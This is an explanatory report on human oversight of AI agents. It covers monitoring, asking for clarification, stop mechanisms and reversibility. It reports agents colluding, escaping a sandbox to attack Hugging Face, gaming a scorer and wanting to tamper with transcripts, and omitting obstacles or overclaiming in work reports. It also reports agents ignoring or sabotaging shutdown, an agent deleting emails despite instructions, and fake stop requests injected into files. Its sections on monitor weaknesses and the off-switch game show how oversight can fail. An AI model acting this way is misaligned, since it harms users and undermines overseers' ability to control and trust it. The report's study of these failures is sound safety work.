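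SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is around seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one.

The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the result doesn't account for problems that both they and the monitor missed. OpenAI wanted shorter delays, which could eventually let the system check actions before they run.

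These figures concern coding work. In its later incident report, OpenAI explains that it had focused its monitoring of reasoning on coding rather than on research workloads, such as training and testing new models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a test.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

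Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another through a shared internal server and started exchanging messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

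The timeline combines their findings with OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Hugging Face's later reconstruction, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged messages through the internal server during training | Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
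| 26–27 June | Gained control of the server during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | After another alert, responders discovered the takeover and shut the server down |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after making fixes |
| 8 July | Started a new message board and reached the internet | |
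| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | Took the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 13 July | Took the last actions in the reconstruction | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained extensive access to OpenAI's own infrastructure | A security tool alerted OpenAI |
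| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, informed Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |

If the chance to intervene began with the new message board on the evening of 8 July, OpenAI had about two and a half days to prevent the break-in. The alert that led to its response took 11 days to arrive, and OpenAI then took about one more day to understand the situation and stop the evaluation. That one-day response would have been fast enough to prevent the break-in if the alert had come at the start.

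The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators discovered the link the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By then the attack had largely faded, though no one at OpenAI had stopped the agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity on 12 July to a lack of useful results and to the end of many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they identified.

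Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although it could see only what reached its own systems. It used a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. An organisation that relies on AI to read its logs therefore needs to check in advance that the model will accept them.

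### What observers could have seen in time

Before 8 July, the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May and the staff who handled the June alert both had evidence that agents were communicating in ways nobody had intended. The June responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. But OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response when evaluations resumed. In terms of the intervention condition, people noticed the activity in time to intervene but did not understand its significance soon enough.

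After 8 July, the most obvious sign of a problem was that the agents were communicating at all. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, yet more than 50 of them sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first. An observer would not have needed to interpret the messages. A simple alert for unexpected communication could have been enough, if someone had thought to set one up for the new message board.

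OpenAI could also have watched some agents more closely than others. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. An agent that has worked on a problem for a long time without progress may therefore deserve extra attention, even if it has not yet done anything wrong.

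OpenAI later applied two of its safeguards to records of the incident. In preliminary tests, Codex's automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

An alert a day earlier would have left enough time to stop the evaluation, but staff would still have had to decide to stop it, and in June they had decided not to. The retrospective test is also easier than monitoring for a new kind of failure, because OpenAI had improved its searches for such behaviour after learning what happened. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's claim, which was outside the scope of their investigation.

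### How dependable written reasoning is

Many current models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer or action. A monitor that reads it may detect a harmful plan before the agent carries it out, which gives people more time to intervene.

For this kind of monitoring to work, the model has to write down the reasoning that matters, the text has to reflect what drives its behaviour, and the monitor needs access to the full reasoning. A harmful action that requires little thought may leave no trace in the text.

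Training can undermine these conditions. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. Developers can avoid this by not grading the reasoning during training, but accidental grading has happened, so they also need to check that their training systems follow this policy.

The July incident provides some of the best evidence that agents' reasoning was still informative in 2026. OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the evaluator. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, partly to help their peers. At least 20% of the agents in their data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, so a monitor reading those statements would not have had to infer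 much.

OpenAI also searched the reasoning from earlier training runs. Cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both become more common during the training that contributed to the incident. In at least one run, unauthorised communication between agents became more serious, though not much more frequent. Monitoring this reasoning during training might have revealed the trends weeks before the break-in.

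It is less clear that agents would be as open if they expected someone to read their reasoning and intervene. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If agents wrote their reasoning freely because they expected no one to read it, they might become more guarded once they learn that a monitor does.

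Written reasoning is also selective evidence, because searching it for misconduct finds only the agents that wrote about what they did. Investigators can estimate how many other agents misbehaved only by comparing the reasoning with independent evidence, such as network records. An incriminating passage is therefore a good reason to investigate an agent, but harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

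### OpenAI's monitoring since the break-in

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that the company has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI's longer-term goal is to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools.

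The system has four automated layers, followed by a human response:

1. Activation probes look for signs of misbehaviour in the model's internal calculations.
2. A reviewing model assesses the activity.
3. An investigative agent examines it further.
4. An automated investigation follows.

Such layers can keep costs down if quick checks cover everything and slower ones examine only suspicious cases. But if a quick check wrongly dismisses a case, the later layers can't correct the mistake unless they also examine some of the dismissed cases. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

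OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

If both targets hold, an activity should stop about an hour after it surfaces. That would have been quick enough on 8 July, but an agent that acts every 3 seconds takes 1,200 steps in an hour. The target also seems to leave out any time before the monitor recognises the activity as concerning.

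The rule about pausing may matter more than the time limits. In June, the evaluation continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause. This will probably interrupt harmless experiments more often, but a paused evaluation can usually resume, whereas OpenAI could not undo the break-in.

The chance that a monitor prevents a particular harm is roughly:

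*coverage × detection rate × chance of a timely response*

Coverage is the share of agent activity that the monitor reads. If coverage is 95%, the monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions in what it reads, and half of those detections get a timely response, the system would prevent about 43% of harmful actions. Perfect coverage would raise that figure only to 45%, while a timely response to every detection would double it to about 86%.

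OpenAI has published targets for its response times, but these don't show how often staff meet them. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested the system as it stood on 21 July, before the latest changes, and found several gaps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists monitoring alongside sandboxes, safeguards that block actions and training that makes models better behaved. These other measures matter most for actions an agent can complete before anyone reads an alert.

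## Agents that pause and ask

An agent that stops before a doubtful step and asks a person gives that person as much time as they need, whereas an alert from a monitor may come too late. This works only if the agent notices that it should ask, someone is available and answers well, and the agent acts on the answer. An agent designed for level 5 does not consult its user, so when in doubt it can only skip the step or end the task.

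### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent has a reason to let a person decide. In their model, a robot considers an action that is worth *U* to a human. The robot wants what is best for the human but does not know whether *U* is positive or negative. It has three choices:

- **Act** without asking, which yields *U*.
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
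- **Defer**, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The last row assumes a tired approver who allows 97% of good actions and stops 13.6% of bad ones. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
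|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | – | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | +6 |
| Defer to a tired approver | 0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 20 | about −1.1 |

A perfect judge allows every good action and stops every bad one, so deferring to them is never worse than acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot may have about *U*. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices is:

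*Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }*

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by always switching off, and the second is the harm it would do by always acting. In the example they are 6 and 8, so deferring is worth 6 more than the next best choice, which is switching off.

The robot gains from asking only if it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, and the gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. A robot that treats its objective as certain therefore gains nothing by asking. If it also expects the human to make mistakes, it does better by disabling the off switch. The human's choice also has to depend on what the action is worth. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting.

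### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's experiment with testers. The 97% is the approval rate for all Claude Code prompts, used here as a stand-in for how often users allow good actions.

With this approver, asking is still better than acting without asking, but worse than dropping the action. The approver would have to stop about 27% of bad actions for asking to be better than dropping them. Testers caught 5% after 50 or more prompts, and at that rate the value of asking falls to about −1.8.

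An agent with a tired approver should therefore drop an action like this one, or look for a safer way to reach the goal. It also shouldn't treat a yes as strong evidence that the action is fine, because the tired approver's yes only lowers the chance that the action is bad from 40% to 37%.

Asking can also be pointless for the opposite reason. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting and asking the tired approver are both worth 7.0, so asking takes the user's time and attention without any benefit. Asking a perfect judge would raise the value to 9.

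Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The same reasoning is more worrying when it applies to an adult who approves prompts carelessly. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot that is sure of its goal has a reason to bypass anyone it considers unreliable. Two later analyses reach similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off if it is too certain what that human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot facing a human of limited rationality leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. In these models, better human judgement therefore has the further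 benefit of preserving the agent's reason to ask.

The theorem does not show that today's agents will defer. It assumes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human and which calculates its uncertainty correctly, and developers do not build language models that way. An agent that does not detect its uncertainty will not compare the three choices.

### When Claude Code stops by itself

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity.

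Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 completed turns by why it had stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Anthropic sees the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may influence the results. Some pauses also show little restraint, since an agent without a password may stop because it cannot continue. Only about one in nine stops was a request for approval. The study cannot show how often Claude should have asked but didn't.

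Still, many of these questions are easier to answer well than a permission prompt. To answer "Should I delete only your files, or everyone's?", the user has to know what they want, not what a shell command will do, so the poor detection rates for dangerous commands may not apply to clarifying questions.

Such a question could also give automated reviewers a statement of the permitted scope, which they often lack. In tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, adding one sentence about the scope reduced the share of out-of-scope actions that Claude Code's reviewer missed from 67% to 8%. Users rarely think of that sentence in advance, but an agent could get it by asking at the right moment.

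### Whether agents notice what is missing

Researchers test this by removing information from a task and giving the agent a way to ask for it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model shorten 500 real problem reports from software projects until important details were missing. A second model, which could see the full report, played the user. When the agents had to ask questions, their success rate on the vague reports was up to 74% higher than when they worked without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full reports.

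However, the agents rarely asked on their own. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full or a shortened report and decided whether to ask. The neutral instruction was that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one was that asking was critical to success. "Missed" is the share of shortened reports on which the agent didn't ask, and "needless" is the share of full reports on which it did.

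| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures when given the stronger instruction. Llama asked about almost everything, DeepSeek asked less than before, and Qwen never asked, although it solves programming tasks about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Developers therefore cannot rely on an instruction to make an agent ask at the right times.

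All six models are now old, and the shortened reports were obviously vague from the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on gaps that mostly become visible only during the work. Each of the 300 tasks has three to five gaps. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and other tasks contain contradictory requirements. The agent can question a simulated person, who answers only questions about the gaps.

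The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Model | Database tasks completed | Gaps resolved | Software tasks completed | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% → 5% | 14% | 67% → 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 17% | 23% | 67% → 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 35% | 59% | 85% → 5% | 36% |
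| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 39% | 61% | 69% → 9% | 35% |

The completion rates make the agents look worse than the gap figures do, because a task counts as completed only if the agent resolves every gap. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in only 41% of tasks. The share of gaps resolved is more informative for oversight. In software tasks, no model asked successfully about even 40% of what it needed to know.

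An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also count wasted questions. Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps resolved. Their combined score is:

*Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The best Ask-F1 in the tests was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks. On software tasks, only 26% of the same model's questions were relevant.

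Users can't prevent later interruptions by answering every question at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description. An agent left running overnight may therefore guess an answer, or stop after 20 minutes to ask a question and wait until morning for the reply.

### Training agents to ask

According to Trinh and colleagues, common benchmarks encourage guessing because an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores as well as one that asked. To encourage asking instead, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked more relevant questions, resolved more missing requirements and completed more tasks. The gains carried over between database and software work, which suggests that the model learned more than the typical questions for one field.

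*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of information affect success in software tasks, then designs training objectives around the results, so that the reward depends on the value of the missing information. This could discourage trivial questions, such as the level 4 agent's request to confirm a report's format. But the information that helps an agent finish a task is not always the information that keeps it from doing harm. For example, an agent can succeed at deleting a folder without knowing that the folder belongs to someone else.

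An agent that asks more questions is not necessarily better at doing what its user wants. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone. Given clear instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94% of the easier tasks and 71% of the harder ones, but it completed only 44% of tasks that depended on personal preferences, such as ordering lunch. It asked an average of 0.4 questions per task, and insufficient clarification caused two thirds of its failures on the preference tasks. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions but did worse.

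*KnowU-Bench* also measures whether an agent accepts a refusal. Asking first does not protect the user if the agent carries on after a no. In some tasks, the agent proposes something on its own initiative, such as ordering coffee when the user arrives at work, and the simulated user says no. The model with the best score dropped the idea in 83% of such cases.

Agents also still ask many unnecessary questions. *iPrefBench* (October 2026) tests phone agents on tasks where some missing details are available from the user's history and others only from the user. Between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. At 60%, an agent asks two unnecessary questions for every three necessary ones, which could tire its user much as frequent permission prompts do.

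### Obstacles that agents leave out

The perfect judge in the off-switch game knows how good an action is, but a real user often knows only what the agent has reported. Suppose an agent has to total a company's sales and one region's file is missing. It could ask for the file or mention the gap in its report, but it could also add up the remaining files and report a plausible total without saying that anything was missing.

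In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". The new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent's actions can improve while its reporting of problems gets worse. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, but other software that runs the models may not include these instructions.

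The problem also occurs in other developers' models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents that had to review a set of files read all of them. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs where they overclaimed than in runs where they opened every file.

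*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the misleading claims it classified overstated how much the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded its work to a different branch from the one the user's pull request followed, so the pull request never received the changes. The agent may well have believed its own report. If so, training it to ask when unsure would not have helped.

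In other cases the agent has the information but doesn't volunteer it. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared what agents could answer about the state of their work with what a reader could learn from their reports. When asked, the agents answered correctly on 93.6% of the points, but their reports included only 52.0%. Reading everything visible in the terminal raised the share to 73.6%. Some of the omitted points mattered for a supervisor's decisions.

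Rewritten reports of about the same length conveyed more, so lack of space does not fully explain these omissions. Users could recover some of the missing information by questioning the agent, but they can't be expected to anticipate every workaround or changed assumption. A product could instead make the agent answer a few fixed questions before it finishes, such as which obstacles it met, what it assumed and which parts of the task it did not do.

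## Stopping a running agent and undoing its actions

When an agent takes a harmful step without asking, someone has to stop it and repair the damage. Some methods of stopping an agent work only if the agent obeys.

### Four kinds of stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model acts only through the program that carries out its tool calls. Whoever controls this program can stop the model from acting, regardless of what it produces. They can also withdraw the model's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts and services).

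| Stop | Needs the agent's cooperation? | What it can leave half done |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to stop | Yes | The agent chooses where to halt, and may carry on |
| Pausing it | No, if the program enforces the pause | Commands already under way may finish; files can stay half edited |
| Ending its process | No | A half-written file; jobs on other computers keep running |
| Withdrawing its credentials | No | The process can still change local files; outside services may have accepted earlier requests |

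Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If the user asks it to stop, it can finish the current record and report how far it got. If the user ends the process, a record may exist in both databases. Withdrawing only the agent's access to the new database could be worse, because a badly written script might keep deleting old records it can no longer copy.

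Asking the agent to stop is therefore often the cleanest way to halt it, but an enforced stop is needed in case it doesn't comply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning and escalate from slowing the agent down to pausing, isolating and terminating it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) makes the same point using industrial emergency stops, which are part of the machine's surroundings rather than the process they halt.

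### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not stop an agent that was deleting her emails. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer. Yue's posts and screenshots show what happened:

1. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to," in a post that Willison quotes.
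2. The real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The software compressed the earlier conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost.
3. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, and to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. It kept issuing commands.
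4. Yue ran to the Mac mini where the agent was running and ended its processes.

The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*.

The intervention condition failed because stopping the agent took too long. Yue noticed and understood the problem quickly, since she objected by 6:01. But two minutes passed between her first objection and her last message, and she still had to reach the computer. An agent that acts every 3 seconds would take 40 steps in that time.

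Yue could save each email by stopping the agent before it reached that email, so running to the computer could still save whatever was left. Emails already deleted could be saved only if Yue could restore them. Some may have been recoverable, because a comment in one of the agent's commands mentions moving emails to the trash.

Yue might have stopped the agent faster by sending the single word "stop". PC Gamer reports that OpenClaw is supposed to abort when it receives that word on its own, which she never sent. If so, the software would have acted on the word directly but passed her longer messages to the model as ordinary text. Few people in a hurry would think to send the word alone, and with a stop button they wouldn't need to.

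The agent later saved the rule about waiting in a memory file that survives compression, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. However, the agent could still ignore the rule. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Compression had removed a user's instruction in 28 of the reports, and the agent ignored an instruction in 38. Giving the agent read-only access to the mailbox until Yue had approved its suggestions would have protected her against both problems.

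### Designing an emergency stop

Users have a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues found no such documentation for four others that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. These four may have undocumented controls, but users are unlikely to find them in an emergency.

Some enterprise platforms can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If one of a company's 50 agents misbehaves, stopping it also interrupts the other 49, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

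A stop control also needs someone willing to use it. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of a station escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders passed him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Similarly, the staff who handled OpenAI's security alert in June 2026 decided the evaluation could continue.

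Giving everyone the power to stop an agent creates the opposite problem. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. A sensible policy would let many people pause an agent, since a mistaken pause usually does little harm, but require proof of identity from anyone who wants to delete or restart it.

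An automatic trigger can stop an agent when no person is watching. Claude Code, for example, returns control to the user after repeated blocked actions. Perez also cites a monitor that detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At 3 seconds per step, that gives about 11 seconds of warning, which is too short for most people to respond but long enough for software to pause the agent. A false alarm would then cause a short delay, provided that the task can resume safely.

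*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its permitted boundary. Sentry monitors the agent from outside the computer the agent runs on. That is fast enough for almost any agent, but Sentry responds only to boundary violations. An agent that deletes the wrong records in a database it is allowed to use would not trigger it.

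If a user stops only the main agent, its subagents may keep running. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that withdrawing an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of subagents, so that nobody has to find each one. This would not cover credentials that an agent obtained elsewhere. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents had Hugging Face credentials that only Hugging Face could have cancelled.

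In February 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic's Cowork skips a scheduled task if the app is closed when the task is due, then runs it automatically once the app reopens. Closing the app therefore only postpones the task, and canceling it also requires changing the schedule.

Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models independently coded about 1,400 incidents, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacle was mostly technical for agentic systems, while for informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, it was mostly a lack of clear authority to intervene.

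### Whether models comply with a request to stop

Theory gives reasons to expect agents to resist shutdown. An agent that has been switched off cannot finish its task, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. The off-switch game describes an exception, in which a robot that is unsure of its goal gains by letting a person decide whether to switch it off.

Perez reports that in early experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which covered more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

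*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more ordinary situations. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and had each model respond. The requests ranged from "stop now" to a notice that the task was cancelled. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers.

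The table shows the command-line tasks. For the last column, the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or query result, and the right response was to ignore it.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
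| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models could not check who sent a stop request, those that stopped most reliably were also the easiest to stop with a fake one. Some apparent resistance to stopping may therefore be caution about prompt injection. The signature check seems to help models both obey real requests and reject fake ones, but they did not have to use it, so part of the improvement may have come from telling them that a trusted operator existed.

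Doubt about the sender cannot explain every failure. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models prioritized the unfinished task. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to finish quickly. In other cases, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

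Researchers disagree about what such results mean for real use. Perez points out that the scenarios with the highest rates are artificial, that models often suspect a test and that nobody knows how often resistance occurs in practice. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test could miss serious resistance. It measures only how an agent responds after receiving a request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant. It also blocked the models' commands, so it did not test whether they would tamper with a stop mechanism.

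Even a low rate of non-compliance matters when there are many agents. If 3.6% fail to comply, a company that asks 100 agents to stop should expect about four to continue, possibly without saying so. In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses neither refused nor asked for a delay, and the agent carried on. The company would have to check that each agent had stopped.

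### Ways to make actions reversible

A slower stop is good enough if people can undo the agent's actions for longer. In the starting case of the database example, the user needed 16 minutes to intervene. If an agent's outgoing emails waited in a queue for 20 minutes, the same user could stop a wrong email before it was sent. But every correct email would also go out 20 minutes late.

A spending limit caps losses but doesn't reverse them. An agent with $100 on a prepaid card can lose no more than that, however late anyone notices. The cap has to apply to all subagents together, since ten subagents with $100 each could lose $1,000.

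A sandbox keeps an agent's changes away from the real system, but useful changes eventually have to be applied there. Staging adds a review before that happens. In *StagedWorkspace* (2026), an agent's edits to office documents remain proposals until someone accepts them. The reviewer sees the changed spreadsheet cells or presentation slides, which are easier to judge than the commands that produced them.

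These methods help only with some actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how well someone could undo their effects. Of these tools, 333 only read information. They placed 31 of the other 203 in the class whose effects can be reversed exactly and 115 in the least reversible class. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, he moved 67 to a less reversible class and only six to a more reversible one, so the original counts may overstate how many tools' effects can be undone.

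Classifying actions this way does not necessarily reduce the number of approval prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded agent runs and counted 1,904 prompts in 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that required approval for every change. However, their rules would have prompted the user before the harmful action in all 29 attacks the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for the simple rule, because they also treated web requests as a possible way to leak data.

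### Rollback systems and their costs

Coding agents increasingly have an undo command, but it may not cover everything the agent does. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose undo log records only changes made with its own file tools. The log would miss a file deleted by a shell command, so the developers added a snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files.

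Zhong and colleagues moved this protection into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores files. Their system, YoloFS, holds back all of an agent's file changes until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.

YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it considered the changes normal, but the user could still reject them. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to see. In a large project, a tired user might accept changes that the agent had overlooked.

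YoloFS hardly interferes with routine work. Claude Code completed 99% of 112 routine tasks with it and 98% without it, and needed the user less often, an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. In the speed tests, YoloFS read and wrote files at most 2% slower than the ordinary filesystem.

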